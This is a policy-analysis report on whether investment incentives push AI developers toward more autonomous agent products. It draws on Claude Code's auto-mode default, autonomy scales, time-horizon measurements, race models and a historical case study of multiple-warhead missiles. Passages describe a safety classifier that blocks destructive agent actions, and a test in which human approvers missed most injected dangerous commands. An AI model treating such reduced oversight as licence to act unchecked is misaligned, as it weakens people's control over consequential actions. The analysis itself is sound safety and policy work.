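# Whether Funding Drives AI Developers to Make Their Products More Autonomous

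## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a user's files, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer to finish a task the user has typed in. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, originally had it ask for approval by default before writing any file or running any command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. The approval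 prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many AI products have become more autonomous since 2023, and people who watch the industry disagree about why. Some suspect that developers loosen the controls because investors, sales targets or contracts reward them for it. Testing this means asking whether a developer with the same models, customers and rivals would have offered less autonomy if it had expected no extra money from offering more. The answer matters to regulators because conditions on investment would do little about a change that users were already making for themselves, while advice to users would do little if a developer had promised the change to its investors.

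### Autonomy as a design decision

Autonomy here means how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability is what the system could do if people allowed it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a scale on this difference. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and they sort agents by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate the scale with a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level, so that only the user's role changes. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

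| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user plans and does the research | Everything; the agent acts only when called on |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works in parallel with the user on divided tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
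| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking the user about directions and sources | Comment, pause and request changes, but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Carries out its own plan and turns to the user only for obstacles, such as a missing password, or for consequential actions | Approve or refuse, and list beforehand the actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report without any input | Read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

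The name of level 4, "approver", can mislead, because a person who approves every command has more control than a user at that level. Feng and colleagues' example of a capable system with low autonomy is an agent that must consult its user before each action. Claude Code with its old prompts therefore belongs low on the scale, and auto mode belongs near level 4. A user can switch between the two with a keystroke, without changing the model.

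Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers decide how autonomous a product is, and that autonomy is not a by-product of capability. If it were, the question about funding would only be about who pays for better models. Their argument rests on a constructed example, which shows that developers can choose but not how much choice the market leaves them. Capability also limits the sensible choices, since few people would leave an agent alone with work it usually botches. Feng and colleagues allow for some influence of this kind, and their proposed test for assigning levels depends heavily on capability. An evaluator gives the agent more and more help until it passes a set of tasks, and the least help it needs determines its level. Two products with identical controls but different models could therefore be assigned different levels.

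*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much the model determines the course of a program. The scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. Claude Code was arguably near the top of this scale both before and after August 2026, because the model was writing and running code all along. The user-centred scale is better for asking why approval disappeared, because it registers a change that the code-centred scale barely does.

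Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the more control users give up, the greater the risk. An experiment by Anthropic complicates this claim. The company paid 1,053 testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that a more autonomous product is always more dangerous, or that a developer who removes a prompt must be trading safety for money.

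A rise in autonomy can mean that products offer more autonomy, that they allow more by default, or that people use more. Developers control the first two, while users strongly influence the third. An explanation that holds for one may fail for another.

### From copilots to unattended work

In 2023 most people knew language models as chatbots or as assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, which wait for a request and which Feng and colleagues place at level 1. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, was one early exception. It had high autonomy, since it let a model set its own sub-tasks and work through them in a loop, but low capability, since the models of that year lost track of the task too often for it to be of much use.

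Companies began to sell agents in earnest about a year later. The start-up Cognition announced Devin, a software-engineering agent, in March 2024, and Mitchell and colleagues date the wider marketing of agents to the end of that year. Google released Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, in December 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which clicks through websites for a user. Feng and colleagues rate Operator level 2 at most.

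In 2026 the change reached default settings. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March, opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, and made it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. In late October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already had an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode by July. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and finished three sets of code changes.

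In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

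### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with their colleagues. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

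p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time an expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, it was around 110 minutes.

METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. The original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little more than a threefold rise in a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because measurements on its older tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, as it had warned since May.

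METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon are human hours, used to measure the difficulty of a task. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours, and agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. More important for the question of funding, the test varies only the difficulty of the tasks and holds permission constant, since every agent works with no user to consult. It measures capability under full autonomy, not what a product's default settings let the same model do. A company could put a model with a 27-hour horizon into a product that stops before every command.

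The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks and then climbs steadily, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

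*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more relevant objection by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than ordinary paid work, so some gap was to be expected, but its size is surprising. The gap affects how to interpret the deployment overhang, which is the difference between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy people give it. If the benchmark horizon is used to measure what a model can handle, the overhang will look huge and users may seem timid, though they may partly be judging messy work accurately.

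### Four explanations and their tests

Improvements in capability make greater autonomy possible, but they don't explain who wants it. There are four main candidates. Scholars of the arms race have argued over a similar list since the 1970s, when they asked who had wanted missiles with several warheads.

This report considers funding incentives first because its main question is about them. A developer acts on a funding incentive when it makes a product more autonomous because it expects investment, revenue or contracts in return. A dated document, such as a board paper or the terms of a financing round, would strongly support this explanation if it tied money to a more autonomous release before customers had asked for one. Evidence that a developer held back such a release while buyers were ready to pay for it would count against the explanation.

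Researchers may also want autonomous systems for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that it could help make AI safe. This is weak evidence of motive, because investors read such statements too. Stronger evidence would be laboratories building highly autonomous agents for their own use, with no plan to sell them. If researchers dropped this work as soon as its commercial prospects faded, that would suggest their own ambition mattered less than money.

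On the demand-pull view, developers supply what users already want. If this is right, users should bypass permission checks while the cautious default is still in place. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with the checks bypassed, but this evidence is limited because users could do so only after Anthropic had built the switch. Praise after a release, such as a head of product telling InfoQ (2026) that "You can now run Claude and actually walk away", is compatible with every explanation. The view would be hard to defend if most users kept the cautious setting until the developer changed it, and many then changed it back.

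If rivalry, the last candidate, is the cause, it should show in the timing of releases. A company that had declined to offer a feature would ship it within weeks of a competitor, and its staff would cite the competitor in internal records as the reason. If a company kept its cautious default long after its rivals had dropped theirs, that would be evidence against rivalry. Rivalry is hard to separate from funding because rivals mostly compete for customers and capital. The two can be distinguished where a developer has no serious competitor but still expects more revenue from autonomy, or where it matches a competitor's release at a loss.

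Anthropic's August 2026 announcement shows how little a single case settles in hindsight, because its details fit different explanations. The company wrote that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which fits demand pull. It advertised that business customers who used auto mode finished about 25% more code changes, which fits the funding explanation. It also compared its resistance to attack with Codex's, as a company worried about a rival might, and mentioned that its own staff already worked in auto mode by default.

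### Why a correlation is not enough

Investment in AI and the autonomy of AI products both rose steeply between 2023 and 2026. Almost any two things that grow steadily over three years will correlate, so these two would correlate whether or not one caused the other.

Funding may have led developers to make their products more autonomous. It is just as possible that investors saw agents beginning to work and funded companies whose products were already autonomous. Better models could also have produced both trends, by making unattended work practical and the companies that sell it attractive to investors. Developers who chose cautious products and failed to raise money may also have closed, and a comparison of the survivors would then be biased toward finding that autonomy and funding go together.

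Whether the funding or the product came first is limited evidence of which caused the other. Investors fund what they expect, so money can arrive a year before a product that the developer had already planned and would have built with other backers. A better test would be a shock to funding that had nothing to do with the products, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. The case that funding is a cause would be much stronger if developers who lost money this way slowed down in loosening their products' default limits on autonomy, while equally capable competitors with secure funding did not.

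## What economic theory predicts about funding and autonomy

Economists faced the same problem of several trends rising together when they tried to explain where inventions come from. In the technology-push account, advances in science and engineering make new products possible and buyers come later, while in the demand-pull account, inventors work on what they expect people to buy. The economist Jacob Schmookler used American patent records to produce the best-known statistical evidence for demand pull. He assumed that many people are able to invent and that they pursue profit, so a larger market, even a potential one, should attract more inventions.

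Schmookler compared up to 23 industries and found that inventors patented more equipment for industries that invested more in it. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the differences in patents. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries, using patents from 443 large corporations, and the figure fell to 54%. Among the industries that produced the inventions, sales alone explained 24% of the differences in patenting, while sales and a rough grading of each industry's technical knowledge together explained 81%, so both demand and technical knowledge mattered. Electronics firms, for example, patented far more per dollar of sales than sugar refiners did.

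Scherer found that patents were most closely related to investment in roughly the year of the invention, which left no time for demand to prompt the invention. Scherer thought this might be chance, or that corporate inventors might anticipate demand. A developer that removes approval prompts before customers ask may likewise be anticipating demand, so early removal doesn't rule out demand pull.

### Needs and demand

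Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies that had made demand pull popular and rejected many of their conclusions. They objected mainly that the studies used "demand" so broadly that it covered quite different influences. In economics, demand means how much people will buy at each price, whereas a need has no price attached. Programmers have presumably always needed software that writes itself, but that need doesn't explain why it arrived in the 2020s. Harro van Lente, who studies technological change, goes further and argues that needs are usually a result of innovation. Once a product succeeds, people credit the need and forget that innovators worked to create that need.

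The strict definition also has a drawback. It counts only priced demand, so under it no truly new product can be demand-led. *On User Needs and Need Determination* (Teubal and Twiss, 1979) points out that a new product comes before its market, so inventors can only respond to something vaguer than a demand curve. The drawback matters less for approval prompts, because the same agent exists with and without them and customers can compare the two.

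Even a large and well-funded market may fail to produce important inventions. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of highly cited wind-power patents fell sharply just as government policy created a multi-billion-dollar market. Likely reasons included early agreement on one dominant design and doubts about how long the policies would last. Removing a prompt is a much smaller change than designing a new kind of turbine, so demand pull is arguably a more plausible explanation for default settings than for the underlying models. Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies and judged the research inconclusive on whether demand or technology drives innovation.

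Investors don't fit neatly into either demand pull or technology push. An investor who funds an unattended agent because they expect customers to pay for it is passing that demand on to the developer. If the customers never come, the same investment looks like technology push. Quantifying the funding incentive and demand separately helps distinguish them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A customer gives a coding agent a task worth $100. Each approval costs $4 in staff time, and a failure causes $1,000 of damage. The agent fails 1% of the time with ten approvals, 3% with three and 6% with none. Its model and tools are the same in all three cases, as in the example Feng and colleagues use for their scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, placing the right level of autonomy where expected harm and the cost of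 review balance.

Suppose the customer bears $200 of the loss from any failure and other people bear the remaining $800, perhaps because faulty code exposes their data. With three approvals, the customer's net value is 100 − (3 × 4) − (0.03 × 200), or $82. The table gives the other values, along with those for a customer who bears the whole loss. It also shows what a developer earns in that case if its price is a quarter of the customer's value.

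| Approvals | Customer's value, bearing $200 of a failure | Customer's value, bearing all $1,000 | Developer's quarter, when the customer bears all | The same, plus $6 from investors per unattended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $58 | $50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 3 | $82 | $58 | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| 0 | $88 | $40 | $10.00 | $16.00 |

A customer who bears $200 wants no approvals, and one who bears everything wants three. A developer that earns a quarter of the value prefers the same number as the customer in both cases. The last column adds investors who take unattended work as a sign of future growth, which makes each unattended task worth an extra $6 to the developer. The developer then prefers no approvals, even though its customers would be better off with three.

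Harm to outsiders, liability and investor reward are therefore separate causes. Even without investors, a customer who bears $200 of the loss gains $6 by dropping the last three approvals, which raises the expected loss to outsiders from $24 to $48. Liability rules change that choice by shifting more of the loss to the customer. Once the customer's share passes $400, the customer does better with three approvals than with none, even though the agent and the funding are the same. The investor reward changes the developer's preference but not the customer's.

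The reward can also make no difference. If the customer bears only $200 of the loss, the developer would remove the approvals even without the $6 reward. Someone looking only at the finished product could not tell this case from one in which the reward changed the decision. Better models can also lead the developer to remove approvals without a reward. If the failure rate without approvals fell from 6% to 4%, unattended work would be worth $60 to a customer who bears the whole loss, $2 more than work with three approvals.

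The last column leaves out the possibility that customers switch to a rival. After paying the developer, a customer who bears the whole loss keeps $30 from the unattended product but would keep $43.50 from a rival's product with three approvals. Cutting the price wouldn't close the gap. Even if both companies gave their products away and the developer also passed the $6 reward on to its customer, the customer would get $46 from the unattended product and $58 from the rival's. If customers are informed and can switch freely, the reward would have to exceed $18 to keep the approvals off. A smaller reward can work only if customers don't notice what a default setting costs them or find it troublesome to switch.

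### When the rival is racing for a prize

Competition protects customers in that example because they bear the losses and the companies compete for their business. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers teams competing to build the first transformative AI, where there are no customers and coming first matters most.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as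 a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also has a cost. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

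s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. If e is 1 and each of two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more chances.

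The model has no investors, but funding can still affect e, the harm a team suffers when a rival wins. If investors abandon whoever comes second, e rises and every team cuts precautions further. Funding and rivalry would then act together, and neither would account for the whole effect. Removing an approval prompt lowers s, the level of precaution, only if the person answering it would have caught a problem, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

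In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-maximising firms can speed up or pause at any time. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, even without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Being able to see each other's progress helps here, because a firm can then respond before its rival builds a large lead.

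The firms hold back because the disaster would ruin them both, which is a real argument against the idea that rivalry leaves them no choice. But it probably applies to few decisions about approval prompts. A botched coding task that costs some outsiders $800 would ruin neither firm, so it is much more like the low-risk case, in which both race.

People in a laboratory race also respond strongly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Setting the maximum chance at 90% instead of 60% made no significant difference to how often people made unsafe moves. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants,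 the most consistent predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but less consistently. Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without a rival. Executives, who have lawyers and boards, may also behave differently from the participants.

### Does competition select for autonomy?

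Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give several reasons why companies build agents despite the dangers, including profit, national security and people's tendency to believe that what benefits them is right. They add that competition between laboratories and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous systems. They cite Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems.

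The argument would apply to products roughly as follows. Developers release agents with different amounts of autonomy. The more autonomous ones do more work per hour of human attention, so they win more customers and capital. Other developers copy them, and cautious developers shrink or close. The average product becomes more autonomous even if nobody wants autonomy to increase overall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that use AI face similar pressure. It predicts that a firm that insists on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI, and that investors will prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

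The weak step in the argument is the claim that more autonomous products win. In the worked example, they win when customers bear $200 of the cost of a failure and lose when customers bear all of it, so the same competition could favor products with approval steps. The argument also doesn't settle whether funding drives autonomy. Selection by customers is a form of demand pull, while selection by investors is a funding incentive that acts on the whole industry, including developers who never considered investors. Selection also requires many variants and some failures, and there are only a handful of leading developers. Autonomy probably spreads faster through developers deliberately copying competitors than through selection.

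Failures also cost developers money, through compensation, lost customers and damaged reputations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. These costs can make a developer more cautious than its customer. The customer who bears $200 wants no approvals, but if each failure also costs the developer more than $50, the developer prefers three approvals to none. With the $6 from investors added back, the developer keeps the approvals only if each failure costs it more than $250.

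Experts disagree about how well this restraint works. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one expert predicts that firms will release models even when they know serious harm is probable. Another expects developers to be careful because they fear an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the backlash that would follow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that safety may be somewhat profitable if the market or fear of regulation demands it, but warns that a race may distort this calculation.

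According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's database will soon hear about it. If the agent instead leaves small security flaws in thousands of programs, the developer may never be blamed or have to pay for the damage, so concern for its reputation won't restrain it.

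### The missing numbers

These models can show that funding could make products more autonomous, and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is. Even in the most detailed calculation, the size of the effect comes from the assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. With an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two methods of calculation. With an assumed 25% chance, it accounts for 44%.

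However, Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed for them to do so. Gan set the strength of the contest to make up the rest, so the contest looks powerful partly because the assumed race is so fast. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The model also cannot compare funding with demand, because customers don't affect the laboratories' payoffs.

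The $6 reward in the worked example is no better supported. A $4 reward would have changed nothing, but a $5 reward would have removed every approval from a product whose customers wanted three. Finding the real figure would require knowing how much more investors pay for a company whose agents work unattended, and whether its managers knew this when they chose the default.

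## Who asked for the multiple-warhead missile

Outsiders can rarely find out what an AI company's managers knew when they chose a default setting. They can learn more about some older technologies, and one of the best documented is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at its own target. The United States put its first MIRVs into service in 1970, and former officials, political scientists and a weapons laboratory have since tried to establish who wanted them.

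The dispute over who asked for the multiple-warhead missile (MIRV) resembles the one over AI agents. Some see developer push, meaning that the people who built the technology started the change, whether for money or out of research ambition. A few argue for a technological imperative, the claim that once engineers can build something, it gets deployed almost regardless of what anyone decides. Others think the government asked for MIRV and paid developers to build it.

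### The case for the laboratories

Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence minister from 1960 to 1966, thought that generals mostly passed on what laboratories wanted. He wrote that it is "the technician, not the commander in the field, who starts the process", a line that the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg quotes in the *Conclusion* to a 1980s study of military research. In his account, a laboratory works out how to make a better warhead, the new warhead needs a new missile, and the missile needs a new system to hold it. Military chiefs then repeat the laboratory's case when they ask for the system.

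In 1978 the journalist Deborah Shapley described "technology creep" in the journal *Science*, a process in which small improvements accumulate until a weapon can do something new, without anyone having decided that it should.

The fullest argument about MIRV itself came from Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California and then research at the Pentagon. His report, *The Origins of MIRV* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1973), gave most attention to rockets that had nothing to do with weapons.

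A MIRV depends on its "bus", a small final stage that carries the warheads once the main rockets have burned out. The bus releases one warhead, fires its motors briefly to change course, and releases the next. American engineers had already built much of this technology for satellites. Able-Star, a rocket stage first flown in April 1960, could shut down and restart its main engine, and two months later it put two satellites into orbit in one launch. In June 1966 a more advanced stage called Transtage placed eight communications satellites in eight different orbits. It pushed each one off with springs, then sped up slightly before releasing the next. *MIRV*, a once-secret history written at Livermore (Buchonnet, 1976), calls both stages direct predecessors of the MIRV bus.

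Leitenberg reprints York's conclusion in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the same work. York held that ideas and people moved among the rocket programs, so if officials had blocked one line of work, it would have continued in another program. He also thought that more than one of the several arguments for deploying MIRVs would have been enough on its own. He concluded that removing a few of these programs or arguments would have made little difference, and that the country would still have had MIRVs at the start of the 1970s.

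York's claim is narrower than Zuckerman's. According to SIPRI's summary, political leaders could generally stop a weapon at any stage if they were strong and willing enough, but MIRV was a special case. York also began the conclusion with "independent and quite disparate military requirements", which led to the different lines of technical work. York was mainly arguing that nobody could have stopped MIRV, and the military could still have asked for it.

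### The decisions, 1957 to 1971

The table, based on Buchonnet and Leitenberg, lists the main steps. Minuteman was the Air Force's main land-based missile, and Poseidon succeeded Polaris in the Navy's submarines.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Considering several warheads or decoys for the Atlas missile | Engineers at Convair, its manufacturer |
| Early 1958 | Listing multiple warheads among the ways to get past missile defenses | A committee set up by the Defense Secretary's office |
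| 1961–62 | Counting more points to aim at than there were Minuteman missiles | Planners of the Minuteman force |
| December 1962 | Halting bids on single-warhead designs and adding a cluster of warheads | The Pentagon's director of research and engineering |
| Summer 1964 | Proposing separately aimed warheads | An Air Force contractor |
| November 1964 | Ordering the Navy to include them in its next missile | Defense officials |
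| Early 1965 | Funding MIRV for Minuteman | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the research director |
| March 1966 | Authorizing Minuteman III, with a larger third stage | The Defense Department |
| 1970 and 1971 | Deploying MIRVs on Minuteman III, then on Poseidon | The Air Force and the Navy |

John Foster, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, told the Senate in 1968 that MIRV began as a way to cover more targets. Planners had more aim points than missiles, and splitting a missile's load would let fewer missiles cover them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird gave similar testimony in 1969. When a senator suggested that MIRV was a response to Galosh, the missile defense around Moscow, Laird replied that Congress had been funding MIRV before anyone knew Galosh existed.

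Leitenberg takes this as very strong evidence that the purpose was to hit more targets rather than to overcome Soviet defenses. But American planners had been preparing for a Soviet defense since 1958, so Laird's dates rule out only a reaction to that particular system. Buchonnet concluded that both purposes mattered and that either would probably have been enough, which supports York. The planners were also partly responsible for the shortage of missiles, because they decided how many targets to list.

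McNamara also used MIRV to resist demands from his own military. The Air Force wanted more missiles than his ceiling allowed, and MIRVs let him multiply the warheads without raising it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were also pressing for a national missile defense that McNamara doubted would work. He could answer that an enemy with MIRVs would overwhelm it at comparatively little cost.

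The Navy's order is the most suspicious step in the sequence. Leitenberg quotes Harvey Sapolsky, a historian of the Polaris program. In November 1963 the Navy's missile office got permission to design a successor to Polaris that could get past city defenses. The contractor submitted its proposal the next summer, just as this work was beginning. By November 1964 defense officials had told the office to include separately aimed warheads and guidance accurate enough to threaten missile silos. They called the change an insurance measure but hardly discussed with the office's staff what it would insure against.

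The contractor did not originate the idea in 1964, although its proposal, taken alone, makes it look as if the contractor told its customer what to order. Buchonnet dates the idea to late 1962 and early 1963 and mentions several independent "inventors". The proposal may still have brought the idea to the Navy.

### The officers who wanted one big warhead

The Joint Chiefs at first strongly preferred a single large warhead, which fits poorly with Zuckerman's view that commanders only repeated what technicians told them. Leitenberg mentions this preference in a footnote and adds that senior civilians, such as McNamara's aide Harold Brown, reportedly "educated" the Chiefs about the advantages of several smaller warheads.

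The advantages were not obvious, because dividing a missile's load greatly reduces its total explosive power. In 1967 another senior official, Paul Nitze, gave Congress an example comparing ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single 10-megaton one. Together, the ten small warheads had a twentieth of the explosive power, but they would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

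Brendan Green and Austin Long describe the resistance in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), drawing partly on the political scientist Ted Greenwood's research. Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have launched the missiles, doubted that the smaller warheads would destroy their targets, and some officers distrusted the complicated bus. The air staff also understood that MIRVs would weaken its case for more missiles, and supported them only when that case was hopeless. Outside the office that developed ballistic missiles, the Air Force "had to be brought along or bought off". As part of this effort, McNamara's office agreed to fund the Mark 17, a warhead of several megatons. Navy officers feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding.

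The Air Force wanted to spend money on more missiles and the Navy wanted to spend it on ships, so both services had financial reasons to resist MIRV. Expected funding can hold a technology back when an organization would rather spend the money on something else.

The resistance also complicates the idea of demand pull. McNamara's office, which controlled the budget, wanted MIRV, but many of the officers who would have to use it did not. A company that buys a coding agent may be similarly divided, with managers who want it to work unattended and programmers who would rather check each step. Anyone citing evidence that "the customer" wanted more autonomy has to specify which group wanted it.

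The request for MIRV came from civilian officials with ties to the laboratories. York, Brown and Foster had each directed Livermore before taking charge of research at the Pentagon. Buchonnet found support for multiple warheads in the Air Force command that developed ballistic missiles. Zuckerman was arguably right that technical people started the process, but they did not need generals to speak for them because some now worked in the office that placed the orders. They may have brought the laboratory's ambitions with them, or they may have been better than the generals at judging what McNamara needed.

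### Who hired the scientists

In the *Conclusion*, Leitenberg calls Zuckerman's account "fatuous". He argues that political and military leaders put the scientists in the laboratories and paid them, and the scientists did their jobs. Shapley's technology creep is also deliberate, in his view, because governments set up military research to produce it. He relies on the detailed studies of MIRV by Greenwood, Sapolsky and Ronald Tammen, all of which, he writes, demonstrate an explicit policy interest in having it.

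His reply to York in *The Origin of MIRV* is that officials were already asking for a way to deliver several warheads, apart from the Transtage program. Transtage may have made it easier to argue that MIRVs would work, but, he writes, "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons." The dates partly support him. The eight-satellite launch came more than a year after McNamara had funded MIRV for Minuteman, although Able-Star had flown well before that funding.

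Leitenberg also complains that York gave five and a half pages to Transtage and little more than two to Minuteman III, and that he cited none of the three studies. The complaint about citations is a little unfair, because Greenwood's study first appeared in August 1973, the same month as York's report.

Leitenberg is too quick to infer who chose a technology from who paid for it. The government paid for Transtage, but according to a 1973 article that Buchonnet excerpts, its designers had no specific mission in mind. In that case the government bought a general capability, and people found uses for it afterwards. A government can set up a laboratory, approve its budget every year and still learn what to ask for from the people who work there.

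Formal requirements have a similar problem, since the people who want the work may help write them. In 1964 the Pentagon's research director commissioned a seven-month review, called PEN-X, of what American missiles should carry over the next ten years. The staff who wrote its more than 80 papers included people from defense contractors, the Air Force and Navy missile offices, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the weapons laboratories. Buchonnet found it hard to tell how much the review influenced the final design.

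The decision of December 1962 is even harder to interpret. That month, the research director halted the single-warhead bids, and the Aerospace Corporation, which advised the Air Force, circulated a memo on a design with several warheads. The memo used Livermore's estimates of how much explosive power a warhead of a given weight could have. Its recommended weight and power were essentially those of the warhead that the Air Force deployed eight years later. Buchonnet gives only the month, so it is unclear whether the memo or the director's order came first. The director may have been adopting a proposal from the people who would do the work, or they may have been answering a request.

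The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* describes the released copy of Buchonnet's history as heavily excised. *Learning from History* (1979), a review of three missile histories, reports that Greenwood relied on interviews and kept the full documentation in his own files. More documents might not settle the matter, however, because Buchonnet says the decisions depended largely on the convictions and prejudices of individual policymakers, and that most of the evidence about these "was not recorded".

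### Development without deployment

Leitenberg makes a better argument by distinguishing between developing a weapon and deploying it. A government that has paid to develop a weapon can still decide not to buy it. York's conclusion does not separate development from deployment. Its last line refers to MIRVs "developed on ICBMs" (long-range missiles), where Leitenberg assumes York meant "deployed".

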